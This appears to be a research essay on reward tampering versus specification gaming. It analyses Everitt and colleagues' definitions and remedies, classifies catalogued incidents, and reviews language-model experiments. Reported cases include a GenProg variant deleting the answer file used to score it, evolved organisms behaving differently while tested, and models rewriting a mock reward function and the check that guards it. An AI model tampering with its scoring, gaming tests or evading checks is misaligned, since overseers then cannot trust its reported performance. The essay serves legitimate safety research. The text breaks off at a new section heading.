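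The same approach could be applied to the sensor, with the agent working out what today's sensor, its lens uncovered, would show in each predicted future. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues agree that this would solve the problem, but they don't propose it because designers can't supply the observation function. A reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer that takes a string of bits as input, so the agent can run it on any input. The observation function takes a state of the world as input, so a designer would have to specify how everything that might come before a camera's lens turns into pixels. This takes a few lines of code for a gridworld but is usually hopeless for a real room. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, considered a similar agent that would maximize the reward as it was before any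 distortion by the sensor. They too feared that specifying the distortion would be too hard in most settings.

### Rewards based on the whole history

A designer can instead let the reward function use the full record of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then some reward function of this kind avoids the input tampering problem (Claim 7). It rewards the agent only as long as the record shows that the agent has followed that policy. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, it would reward only an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops.

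*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contains a more general form of the argument. If there is at least one history in which the agent behaves acceptably, a reward function can make acceptable behaviour optimal by giving reward every few steps if and only if the agent has behaved acceptably so far.

Both results prove that a suitable reward function exists, but they don't show how to find it. A designer who knew the right sequence of moves could program them directly and wouldn't need reinforcement learning. A useful reward function detects when the task is done and leaves the agent to discover how to do it. On a board with a known layout, the function could use the agent's moves to detect that the agent had stepped on a tampering tile, and stop giving reward. But nobody can list every sequence of actions that might leave a robot's lens covered. A reward model trained to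 recognize acceptable histories would need enough capacity and data, and it would have to generalize correctly to histories it hasn't seen.

The condition in Claim 7 also excludes some tasks. In an unpredictable or unfamiliar environment, a reliable policy usually exists only if the observations carry some information about the task. A history-based function also gives no protection against reward function tampering, because it can't withhold reward once the agent has replaced it.

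### Rewards based on what the agent believes

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then judge outcomes by the state of that model, not by what its sensors show. The paper's example is Hibbard's own dogs, which were out of sight in the kitchen as Hibbard wrote. Hibbard cared how they were and had an opinion on it without seeing them, and so had a motive to avoid delusions about them.

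In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the world contains a yes-or-no variable that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent guesses the next value and scores 1 if it is right. It can also switch on a delusion box, which lets it control what its sensor shows. If the score depended on the sensor reading, the agent could make the reading match its guess and score 1 every time. Hibbard's agent instead scores when its guess matches the variable in its learned model. With the box off, it knows the answer on three steps out of four and guesses at random on the other, for an average of 3.5/4 = 0.875. With the box on, it can no longer track the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

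Hibbard offers these as examples, not as a general proof. They also depend on randomness, because in a fully predictable world an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its sensors and has no reason to protect them. The designer must also describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in that model.

Everitt and Hutter found a gap in the argument. An agent with perfectly accurate beliefs can still value a faked camera image if its utility function refers to the image, because what the camera shows is a fact about the world. They proved that an agent has no reason to delude itself directly if its utility function does not depend on the condition of its sensors.

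Everitt and colleagues write the belief-based reward as R(Bₜ; Θ). The belief state Bₜ is a summary of past actions and observations that the agent's predictive model uses to forecast what comes next. It may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that such a utility function still depends on the entire history, because the model does. A history-based function can therefore capture any task that a belief-based one can, but the belief-based function has a convenient summary as its input.

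The agent might now want to influence its predictive model. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that an object is a diamond rather than a rock. One model might encode this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the model switches encodings and the reward function stays the same, the function starts to reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that considers how this would change its later actions (a TI-considering agent) may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8), and so to resist further training. An agent that ignores this effect (a TI-ignoring agent) has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

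Even then, the belief state has to contain the facts that matter to the task. A model that learns to predict observations needs to track the real diamond only if the diamond may affect later observations. The gridworld meets this condition because the view is clear at the start and a fifth fake clears it again. If four fakes hid everything permanently, the model could stop tracking the real diamond and predict the view just as well.

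The reward function also has to interpret the belief state correctly. If it rewards belief states that don't represent success, the agent can earn reward by getting into them. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to alter its predictive model, so the way the model encodes the world stays stable and the beliefs are readable at least in principle. Everitt and colleagues leave the question of whether designers can encourage transparent beliefs to future experiments.

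Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* addresses the worry that the agent's model may be wrong. Hibbard points out that an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. That is a good reason to expect capable agents to have accurate models, but accurate beliefs don't help if the reward function can't decode them.

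Belief-based rewards also do not prevent other kinds of gaming. If the library robot earns a point each time it believes it has shelved a book, it can collect forty points by shelving the same book forty times, even though all its beliefs are correct.

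## Did the definitions draw on recorded incidents?

The definitions mostly did not draw on recorded incidents. Everitt and colleagues took both kinds of tampering from earlier theoretical work on idealized agents. The 2019 version of their paper used incidents of AI systems cheating mainly as examples of gaming, a problem they wanted to separate from tampering. In the 2021 version, every example of tampering that they labelled as real concerned animals or people.

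### Self-modifying agents and delusion boxes

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward function tampering, in work published in 2007. He was designing Gödel machines, which can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. The design made tampering possible, so the problem came up without a machine first having to misbehave. His remedy was to have the machine judge simulated futures by its current reward function, an approach Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization.

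Most other parts of the paper have similar origins. Dewey discussed the same remedy in 2011, as did Orseau and Ring. The TI-considering agent is a formal version of Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents will want to preserve their goals so that their future actions keep serving those goals. The TI-ignoring agent adapts algorithms that Orseau and Armstrong devised in 2016 to make agents safe to interrupt. Everitt and colleagues present input tampering as their name for Ring and Orseau's delusion box problem, and their belief-based rewards are Hibbard's proposal. All of these are arguments about what an idealized agent would do, and their validity doesn't depend on whether any system has done it.

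Everitt had also worked on the subject for some years. In 2016 Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied rational agents that can modify their own policy and utility function, and identified the assumptions that Omohundro's argument needs. In 2017 Everitt, Krakovna and others extended the Markov decision process to allow for corrupted rewards. Their model covered unintended reward from any source, so it treated tampering and misspecified reward functions together. Everitt's 2018 doctoral thesis already contained current-RF optimization, under the name "simulation optimization", and the two kinds of current-RF agent, under the names "corruption aware" and "corruption unaware".

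The distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering dates from about the same time. In November 2017 DeepMind published a suite of gridworlds, whose authors included Everitt, Krakovna and Orseau, that tested reward gaming and robustness to self-modification as separate problems. Each environment also had a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measured whether the agent behaved as the designers intended. This resembles the later contrast between observed and intended reward. The 2019 version of the tampering paper cites both the gridworlds work and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), which Everitt also co-wrote, for the distinction between gaming and tampering.

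Krakovna's catalogue of AI systems gaming their objectives came out in April 2018, between those two publications, so it can't have been the source of the division in the gridworlds. But some of the incidents in it were older, and the researchers at DeepMind knew at least the famous ones, so the dates alone don't rule out that those incidents influenced the division.

### Which examples did the authors call real?

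Everitt and colleagues labelled their examples by whether they had happened, so the labels show which incidents the researchers believed were on record. The table compares the main examples of tampering in the two versions.

| Example | August 2019 | March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rats and people with electrodes in their brains | real | real |
| Running arbitrary code from inside *Super Mario* | half-real | partially real |
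| Social media algorithms influencing their users | possibly real | a hypothesis in the introduction |
| Robot hand that only looks as if it holds an object | real | absent |
| Robot that fools a reward function with coloured tape | hypothetical | absent |
| Self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug | hypothetical | hypothetical |
| Delusion box | hypothetical | hypothetical |
| People using virtual reality | absent | real |

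In a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. This is an indirect precedent for AI, because the experimenters had implanted the electrode and supplied the button, and the rats only had to discover that pressing it felt good. Still, the experiment is a recorded incident that influenced the field, if only through the word "wireheading".

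The *Super Mario* example is based on a real bug in some versions of the game, which lets a player run arbitrary code by taking a specific sequence of actions. People found this exploit, but Everitt and colleagues added the hypothetical step in which a capable agent uses it to set its own score. The coloured tape example draws on a 2018 result from Eykholt and colleagues, who showed that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a neural network classify it as a 45 speed limit sign. Everitt and colleagues then imagined a factory robot that puts up tape around the building until its reward function registers all the boxes as in place. Both examples start from something that people did to a machine and suppose that an agent could learn to do it too.

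The robot hand is therefore the only example in the table that Everitt and colleagues called real and in which an AI system did the cheating. Amodei, Christiano and Ray had reported it in 2017. A person watching the robot judged whether it had grasped an object, and the robot learned to place its hand so that it appeared to have done so. Everitt and colleagues removed the example from their paper between August 2019 and March 2021 and don't explain why. Their new definition of input tampering may have excluded it, since a hand that moves in front of a fixed camera arguably doesn't change how the image reflects the task. They may also have dropped it just to shorten the list.

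The 2021 version has eight lettered examples of tampering. Five are hypothetical, including two that are the paper's own gridworlds, and one is partially real (*Super Mario*). The two real ones are the electrodes and virtual reality, which people use partly to fool their own reward systems into registering more interesting surroundings than they are in. The only existing AI systems that the paper suggests may already tamper are social media algorithms, and only if they influence users' emotional state to get more "likes" and their intended task is to serve useful content.

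Authors often choose examples because they are easy to explain, so a list of examples is weak evidence of where an idea came from. But Everitt and colleagues also cite no recorded incidents when they ask whether a reinforcement learning agent could find such exploits. They argue that it could in principle, because people can see how the exploits would yield reward and there is no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximize reward couldn't see it too. They add that current agents mostly lack the capability for serious tampering. If they had based the definition on incidents, this would have been the natural place to cite them.

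### The catalogues as evidence of gaming

The August 2019 version cited three catalogues of incidents in a section on reward gaming: a list by the writer Gwern Branwen, one by the researcher Alex Irpan, and a collection by Lehman and colleagues of surprises from digital evolution, in which programs improve by mutation and selection. It also described two incidents. In one, an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* went round in a small circle, hitting the same targets for points and crashing into other boats. In the other, an agent playing *Road Runner* got itself killed at the end of the first level to avoid the harder second one.

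A third example, marked "possibly real", is a lift whose designer wants to reduce waiting. If the reward is minus the total waiting time, the lift picks people up promptly but gets no reward for letting them out. If the designer counts travel time as well, the lift serves the lower floors well but neglects the upper ones at busy times. Squaring the times produces sensible behaviour, because one very long wait then reduces the reward more than several short ones. The designer repairs the reward function at each stage, and the lift never interferes with it.

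Belief-based rewards don't prevent this kind of gaming, so Everitt and colleagues suggested letting the user correct the reward function as the agent operates, or designing the agent not to take its reward function literally. The catalogues therefore supplied examples of a problem that the paper's main designs were not meant to solve.

Everitt and colleagues were less careful about this in the conclusion of the 2019 version, where they wrote that any mechanism for checking a complex task will have imperfections that an intelligent agent can exploit, and that researchers had already observed and recorded many examples. They cited Lehman and colleagues, whose collection they had used a few pages earlier to illustrate gaming. In the same passage of the 2021 version, they warn only that the agent may inappropriately influence the mechanism, and they no longer mention recorded examples. They also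 removed the section on gaming, although they still cite Krakovna's and Lehman's work when they explain how gaming differs from input tampering. They relied less on incidents as their definition of tampering became narrower.

### Krakovna's account

The best evidence that the definitions drew on recorded incidents is a comment by Krakovna, looking back on the catalogue, that the examples had helped in trying to clarify the distinction between gaming and tampering. Everitt and Hutter wrote the paper's first version alone in August 2019, and Krakovna and Kumar had joined them by 2021.

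Krakovna probably wrote the comment before April 2020, when DeepMind (2020) put the catalogue's total at around 60 examples. The comment counts 50, made up of 30 when the catalogue appeared in April 2018 and 20 added since. The numbers aren't enough to tell whether Krakovna wrote it before or after the first version of the paper.

Krakovna's comment also distinguished gaming from tampering differently from the 2021 definition. In the comment, gaming exploits a badly designed reward function, whereas tampering exploits one that is incorrectly implemented or embedded in the environment. The boat race is gaming because the designers had chosen the wrong score. But Krakovna counted it as tampering when an agent found a bug in the arcade game *Qbert* that made the platforms blink and gave the agent millions of points. Under the 2021 definition, tampering depends on whether the agent interfered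 with the reward process, and a bug in a game can give an agent points without any such interference. If the examples did help to shape the final definition, the authors changed the distinction again afterwards or chose between competing versions of it.

In the same comment, Krakovna wrote that there were no real examples of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because the agents of the time had too few actions available. Krakovna thought this would be qualitatively different from the many cases of agents exploiting bugs. The lack of examples in the catalogue is some evidence that there were none, because its criteria expressly included agents that hack their reward function. But the catalogue could include only what people had noticed and reported. Most of its entries came from older lists and from volunteers, and Krakovna estimated having spent about ten hours on it.

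Krakovna also used the catalogue to argue that safety problems need general solutions, and this use may have mattered more to the paper. She found that people who hear about one incident tend to reply that the designer can just close the loophole. When they see fifty incidents, they find it harder to believe that closing loopholes one at a time will be enough. Everitt and colleagues expected a sufficiently capable agent to get around most attempts to protect the reward process, so they sought general solutions in the form of designs that would remove the incentive to tamper however capable the agent became.

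### Definitions fitted to remedies

Everitt and colleagues say they wrote the paper because, although the literature already contained several good methods, it was not always clear what safety property each one provided or under what assumptions. For instance, Orseau and Armstrong had called an agent safely interruptible if it acts as would be optimal in a world without interruptions, but had not explained how this affects its incentives. In their blog post, Everitt and colleagues explain that with a clear design principle and a precise account of the problem it solves, we don't have to guess which agents are safe.

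This suggests that Everitt and colleagues drew the boundaries of tampering largely to match the remedies. Current-RF optimization addresses reward function tampering, and belief-based rewards address input tampering. Feedback tampering, the third type in 2019, had its own set of remedies. Other gaming is not counted as tampering because none of the main designs prevents it. The same motive would explain why they treat input tampering separately even though they regard it as a variety of gaming, since it is the variety they had a specific remedy for. They never say they chose the categories this way, so this is an inference from how they arranged the paper.

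The recorded incidents probably had more influence on the outer boundary of the definitions. They included many well-documented cases in which a system got undeserved reward without interfering with the reward process, and a useful definition of tampering had to exclude those cases. Krakovna's comment fits this reading, as does the 2021 version, which Krakovna co-wrote and which explicitly excludes gaming, though no document shows which author was responsible for which change.

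If this is right, the incidents are a fairly independent test of the definitions. If the definitions had been written to fit the catalogue, we would expect them to sort its entries neatly.

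## Which incidents in the older catalogues count as tampering?

Before large language models came into wide use, researchers had already collected dozens of incidents in which an AI system earned a high score without doing its task. Everitt and colleagues state their definitions for formal models, where the reward function and the intended conditions come labelled. Incident reports rarely label either, so anyone who wants to apply the definitions has to work through five questions:

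1. What was the implemented reward function, and where did it sit?
2. What conditions did the designer rely on, or what range did the designer intend for the function's input?
3. Did the system's own action break those conditions or leave that range?
4. Did the observed reward rise because of that change?
5. Did anyone use the reward to train or select the behaviour?

The main test for tampering is whether the system's own action broke a condition, which has to concern the reward process. The formal model represents the intended conditions as a set of allowed combinations of state and action, and an agent breaks a condition by taking an action that the set doesn't allow in that state. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper, and the arm found a way to force it open by hitting it against a box. This doesn't count as tampering, because the restriction the arm got round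 was on its body and not on how it was scored.

The system itself must also have broken the reward process. In 2019 programmers accidentally flipped the sign of a text generator's reward, and the generator learned to write obscene text. This was not tampering, because the programmers broke the reward process.

The definition does not require reward to rise, because an agent can tamper by accident and gain nothing. But checking whether reward rose helps distinguish a loophole that training reinforced from a malfunction that the system happened to cause. The last question is whether the number was a reward or only an evaluation score, which matters more for recent language models than for the incidents here.

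When designers did not write down their conditions, the safest ones to use are those the scoring would make no sense without, for example, that a file of correct answers contains the correct answers.

### The two catalogues

Krakovna built her list of specification gaming from earlier lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and added examples that readers sent in. Each entry has to satisfy the stated objective without achieving its purpose, so she leaves out behaviour that is only surprising or only a poor solution. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list stored online in April 2024, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she puts the number of examples at over 70.

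The sources behind the entries range from journal articles to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner, and the one-line summaries are not always reliable. One entry concerns Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that developed its own rules of thumb and won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. According to the list, it won with a very large number of stationary and defenceless ships. But this matches neither of the fleets that *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes. The first was slow and heavily armoured, and the second was mostly unarmoured and very fast.

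The other main collection is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). In digital evolution, a fitness function determines which programs have more offspring, so it acts as a reward function. The paper includes 32 of the 90 anecdotes submitted after a call on the field's mailing lists. The people who submitted them became co-authors, so most of the stories are first-hand.

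Lehman and colleagues sorted the anecdotes into four groups. Only two, badly specified fitness functions and exploited bugs, involve anything like cheating. The other two cover solutions that were better than the researchers expected and solutions that resembled ones found in nature. The two catalogues also overlap: 14 of the 62 entries in the copy of Krakovna's list credit or cite Lehman and colleagues. Both catalogues contain only reported cases, so they can't be used to work out how often systems cheat.

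### Scores that paid for the wrong thing

The boat in *CoastRunners* is the easiest case to judge. It counts as gaming rather than tampering because the boat left the scoring unchanged. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, but it could keep earning reward by going in circles. Krakovna and colleagues explain this as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving some reward for steps on the way to the goal. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent gains reward when some measure of progress rises and loses as much when it falls. Under that rule, a full circle earns nothing, because the agent ends where it began. The boat lost no reward as it circled, so every lap earned more.

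A simulated bicycle on Krakovna's list went round in circles for the same reason. It earned reward for moving towards its goal but lost none for moving away.

Eurisko's fleets also exploited a scoring rule. In the war game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough. The organizers hadn't foreseen this and changed the rules for later tournaments. But Lenat wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about naval warfare, so Eurisko did what he intended. Its design counts as gaming only if we judge it by what the rule writers intended.

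Sabotage can also count as gaming rather than tampering. In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program, an evolved neural network, won many matches by immediately requesting a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed. This was gaming because the network made its opponents crash without changing the rule that a player who crashes loses.

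Krakovna's list has a similar case from 2008 that comes closer to tampering. Researchers evolved players for a strategy game and were more likely to delete those that lost. Several players developed ways to crash the game. Since the game determined who had lost, a crash could stop the reward process before it recorded a loss. If the designers relied on each game running to its end, these players broke an intended condition.

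### The repair program that deleted the answers

GenProg is a tool that repairs programs. Users supply a faulty program and a set of tests, and GenProg evolves variants of the code until one passes them all. A variant's fitness is the number of tests it passes.

In the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, describes some of the tool's stranger repairs. In one set of experiments, the test compared a variant's output with a file of correct output named trusted-output.txt. GenProg's repair deleted that file and output nothing.

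The comparison was the implemented reward function, and the trusted file determined which output it counted as correct, much as the tiles in the gridworld determine whether rocks or diamonds earn points. Variants could access the file while they ran. The comparison makes sense only if the trusted output still exists, so the designers clearly meant the file to stay in place. One variant deleted it and got perfect fitness as a result, and GenProg used fitness to decide which variants to keep. This is the clearest case of tampering in either catalogue. If we treat the trusted file as a second input to the comparison instead of as part of the reward function, the deletion is still tampering, but it is input tampering.

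Lehman and colleagues tell the story slightly differently. After several generations, many perfect solutions suddenly appeared, although the programs were obviously still broken. One variant had deleted all the target files, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and all its peers. Their account doesn't include the detail that the programs output nothing. The two accounts leave some doubt about whether the deletion was enough by itself, but in both, the deletion is what defeated the test.

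GenProg also produced exploits that were not tampering. Given a sorting program to repair, it made the program return an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only that the output was in order. After the developers limited how much processor time a variant could use, it produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

The most instructive of these cases comes from GenProg's work on the programming language PHP. When a program ends, it returns a status code showing whether it succeeded. PHP's test software and GenProg's own software interpreted this code differently, so a certain kind of crash counted as a passed test. GenProg produced a program that always crashed in that way. This was gaming, even though the bug was in the scoring software, because the mismatch existed before the program ran and was unchanged afterwards. A correct program tested next would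 have received the same score as before. Deleting the trusted file was different because it left the test unable to distinguish a correct program from a broken one.

### The rule that credited itself

The evidence from Eurisko is older and thinner. Eurisko stored each of its concepts, including its own rules of thumb, as a record with named slots. One slot, Worth, held a number from 0 to 1,000 rating the concept's usefulness. When several rules could apply, Eurisko gave priority to those with higher Worth, other things being equal. Another slot, My Creator, named the person or rule that first produced the concept.

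*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), by a journalist who interviewed Lenat, describes a run in which the Worth of one newly discovered rule kept rising. The rule did nothing useful. It looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its own name into their My Creator slots.

Johnson doesn't explain how Eurisko calculated Worth, but it presumably raised a rule's Worth when the concepts credited to that rule did well. If so, the rule tampered with the input to that calculation. The calculation itself stayed the same, but the slots it relied on would have named this rule even if a different rule had made the concepts. Unusually, the designer's condition is also in print, because Lenat defines the slot as naming whoever first produced the concept. The rule didn't have to get past any barrier, since Lenat had stored even Eurisko's main control loop among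 the records that Eurisko could edit.

Krakovna's list describes this case as a game-playing agent that accrues points. In Johnson's account, the rule's Worth rose, not a game score, and nothing indicates that the run involved a game.

### Sensors, judges and tests

One entry on Krakovna's list is a tweet from someone who had connected a neural network to a Roomba. The owner rewarded speed and penalized hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back. This is gaming rather than tampering, since the sensors worked as before and had never covered the rear.

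In a simulated task from 2019, an agent called R2D3 was supposed to stack two blocks so that one of them stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. Instead, according to the researchers' report quoted in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent exploited a bug that let it keep the sensor active after contact had ended by pressing an object against it in a precise way. Unlike the Roomba, R2D3 changed what the sensor's signal meant, because the signal afterwards no longer depended on whether anything was touching the sensor.

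Jamming the sensor was input tampering if the reward function read the sensor directly. If the sensor only gave access to a reward elsewhere, it was part of the level, like a lock on a door, and jamming it was gaming.

The robot hand that fooled its human judges by hovering between the camera and the object raises a similar problem. The judges' mistaken feedback trained its reward model. If the designers relied on the judges being able to see whether the hand held the object, the hand's position broke that condition, and the case would count as reward function tampering under the 2021 definitions. Everitt and colleagues had dropped the example by then, however.

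But any hand that grasps an object may pass in front of the camera, and a flat image shows depth poorly. If the designers accepted the camera's view despite these flaws, the hand exploited an existing weakness. Choosing between these readings depends on what the designers expected of the camera, and they may never have thought about it.

The hardest case comes from Charles Ofria, who wanted to study how evolving, self-copying programs responded to frequent mutations without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. At each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while, then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying when they received them.

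Gaming seems a better description of this case than input tampering, though the case appears to fit the letter of the tampering definition. If someone had made such an organism faster in its normal environment, the test would still have shown no copying, so the measurement no longer reflected what Ofria wanted to know. But the organism had done nothing to the test. It only behaved differently while the test was running. If that counts as tampering, so does almost any deception, and the term is no longer tied to interference in the reward process.

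Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms responded by sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their copying and sometimes skipping them. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards. This is gaming on any reading, because the test measured correctly and the organism passed by luck. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

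### Krakovna's verdict on *Qbert*

In 2018 Chrabaszcz and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to train an agent on *Qbert*, with the game's score as the objective. Their report, as quoted on Krakovna's list, describes a bug in which the platforms blinked, the game did not advance to the second round, and the agent quickly collected close to a million points. The researchers didn't know why the game failed to advance.

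Krakovna counted the *Qbert* case as tampering because the fault was in the implementation, but the 2021 definitions are narrower. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function may give unintended high reward in certain states, and an agent can visit those states without affecting how the reward function's input relates to the task. *Qbert* seems to fit this description. The agent's moves led to a state in which the game gave it points, and the report contains no evidence that they changed how the game counted those points. The case would be tampering if the moves had overwritten the memory that the game used for scoring, as players have done in *Super Mario*. Because the cause is unknown, it is more cautious to classify the case as gaming.

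Under Krakovna's standard, most of the exploited bugs in the evolution anecdotes would also count as tampering. Simulated creatures that Karl Sims bred for swimming twitched small body parts very fast. Errors built up in the simulator's simple step-by-step motion calculations during this fast movement and pushed the creatures through the water. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cables that stop aircraft on a carrier deck. It applied forces so large that their values overflowed and the computer sometimes recorded them as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentle braking.

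Feldt's case comes closest to tampering, because the false number went directly into the score. But the controller only found an input that the calculation handled wrongly. It didn't change the calculation, so the simulator would have recorded the same number for any controller that applied the same force.

Teams can use the looser standard to decide whether to rethink the objective or debug the code, but it doesn't separate an agent that interferes with its scoring from one that benefits from somebody else's mistake. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had written a text that treats simulator bugs and reward tampering as separate problems. Their example of a simulator bug is a walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They blame such cases on the designer's false assumptions about the simulated physics.

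Even by the looser standard, Krakovna thought there was no real example of an agent gaining control of its reward channel. The deleted file and the self-crediting rule look like counterexamples, and both are in the 2024 copy of the list. Krakovna may have had a stricter definition in mind. The GenProg variant deleted the file used to score it but couldn't set its score to any chosen value, and neither system was a typical reinforcement learning agent.

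Krakovna suggested that the agents of the time had too few actions available to seize the reward channel, and GenProg fits that explanation well. An agent playing an Atari game can only move a joystick and press a button, while GenProg's variants could do almost anything a program can do. Weimer lists variants that shut down the process that had started them, and others that emailed developers so often that Amazon, whose computers they ran on, suspected a spammer. With that much freedom, even a random search found the file with the answers.

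The table gives the verdicts on the main cases.

| Incident | What decides it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *CoastRunners* boat | It collected rewards that the designers had set | Gaming |
| Distant move in noughts and crosses | It crashed the opponents, not the scoring | Gaming |
| Players that crashed a strategy game | They stopped the program that determined who lost | Meets the definition if the designers relied on games finishing |
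| GenProg, deleted answer file | It removed the standard for correct output | Meets the definition |
| GenProg, program that always crashed | It used an existing fault and left it unchanged | Gaming |
| Eurisko's self-crediting rule | It falsified the record of who made a concept | Meets the definition if the rule counts as the agent |
| Roomba driving backwards | It used a blind spot in working sensors | Gaming |
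| R2D3's wall sensor | It made the sensor signal contact without contact | Meets the definition if the reward function read the sensor |
| Robot hand | It blocked the judges' view of the object | Meets the definition if a clear view was an intended condition |
| Organisms that stopped copying | They behaved differently during the test | Meets the definition only if their behaviour under test counts as part of the measurement |
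| *Qbert* bug | The game paid points in a faulty state | Gaming, as far as the report shows |

Six entries in the 2024 copy meet the definition on some reading, and no other entry has as good a claim. The definitions easily exclude most entries, but whether five of the six count depends on something that the original reports leave unclear. The definitions therefore sort the catalogue less neatly than one would expect if Everitt and colleagues had fitted them to it.

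### Who is the agent in evolutionary search?

Tampering requires an agent, and in several of these cases it is hard to say what the agent was. A GenProg variant is a piece of code that is run, scored, and then either used to produce offspring or discarded. The score is never fed back to the variant, so the variant can't adjust to it. Everitt and colleagues call any agent that optimizes a reward signal a reinforcement learning agent. GenProg as a whole fits that description better, because it tries variants and keeps those that score well. On this reading, running a variant is one of GenProg's actions, and the variant's fitness is the observed reward.

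This reading makes better sense of the other variants' perfect scores. Suppose GenProg tests 40 variants one after another, and the tenth deletes the answer file. If every later test then gives a perfect score, 31 variants end up with one, and the scores give GenProg no basis for preferring the variant that deleted the file to the 30 tested after it. The deletion gave that variant little competitive advantage, but it changed GenProg's reward function for every later test, just as an agent in the gridworld changes its later rewards by walking over a tile. The deletion counts as tampering on either reading, because the variant's own score also rose.

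Eurisko's case counts as tampering only on the opposite reading, in which the agent is the self-crediting rule rather than the whole program. The rule gained from the false entries, which raised its Worth, but Eurisko as a whole gained nothing, since it then gave preference to a useless rule. If Eurisko is the agent, it merely corrupted its own records. Treating the rule as the agent is less natural than the reading used for GenProg, because the rule probably arose by mutation and did not adjust its behaviour to its score. But the rule did act repeatedly within the program, and its Worth affected how often it could act.

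The 2021 definition doesn't require foresight, so it doesn't exclude these two systems just because they relied on evolution, which Lehman and colleagues note has none. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether a system needs advanced causal reasoning to pursue an instrumental goal, and remark that competence often comes before comprehension. GenProg made random changes to code and kept what scored well, with no model of its test or of the file's importance.

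## Have language models tampered with reward in experiments that made it possible?

Researchers have repeatedly given language models the means to change their own scores, and in several experiments the models did so. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. If it has tools for reading and editing files, it may be able to reach the code that scores it, as GenProg's variants could. Of the five questions for judging an incident, the two that matter most here are whether the number the model changed was its reward and whether anyone trained the model on that number.

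### A curriculum that ended with an editable reward function

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), a much-cited early experiment, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then tested them on a task with an editable reward function. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues rebuilt the series with small changes and described its five tasks.

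In the first task, the model earns reward for agreeing with a user's opinions, and in the second for praising the user's bad poems. In the next two, a user asks whether a checklist for an expensive training run is complete, and the model earns reward for saying yes even though some of its own items are unfinished.

The researchers used the fifth task only for testing. The model has access to a folder that supposedly holds its own training code, and a user asks how many training episodes have taken place. No file contains the answer. One file holds a reward function that always returns the same value, and another holds a simple check that the function is unchanged. The model tampers if it rewrites the function to return a higher value, and it can also rewrite the check to avoid detection.

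*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained by Denison and colleagues rewrote their reward function in less than 1 per cent of trials, although no earlier task had taught them to. Neither retraining on behaviour without gaming nor harmlessness training eliminated the edits.

McKee-Reid and colleagues found no such edits in models without this training. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made none in 10,240 attempts, GPT-4o none in 1,024 and o1-mini none in 256. The researchers then trained GPT-4o mini on the first four tasks in two ways, with three runs of each. The model had a single try at each problem in one method and up to five in the other, where it saw its reward after each failure and reflected on how to do better. In both methods, they trained the model on the successful answers.

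The researchers sampled 1,024 attempts at a time from the trained models. Models that had learned from single tries never edited the reward function, while models from two of the three runs with reflection rarely did. The comparison is weak because two of the single-try runs produced too few successes to continue past the second task.

In the first four tasks, the model games its reward by flattering or misleading, without changing how the score is computed. The edits in the fifth task look like reward function tampering, and they break an unusually explicit condition, because the check exists to keep the function unchanged. But the function was a mock-up and nobody trained the models on its output, so by the 2021 definitions they didn't change their observed reward. The experiment shows that training on milder cheating can lead a model to try, at a low rate, to tamper with an imitation of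 its reward function.

### Training a model on a score it can rewrite

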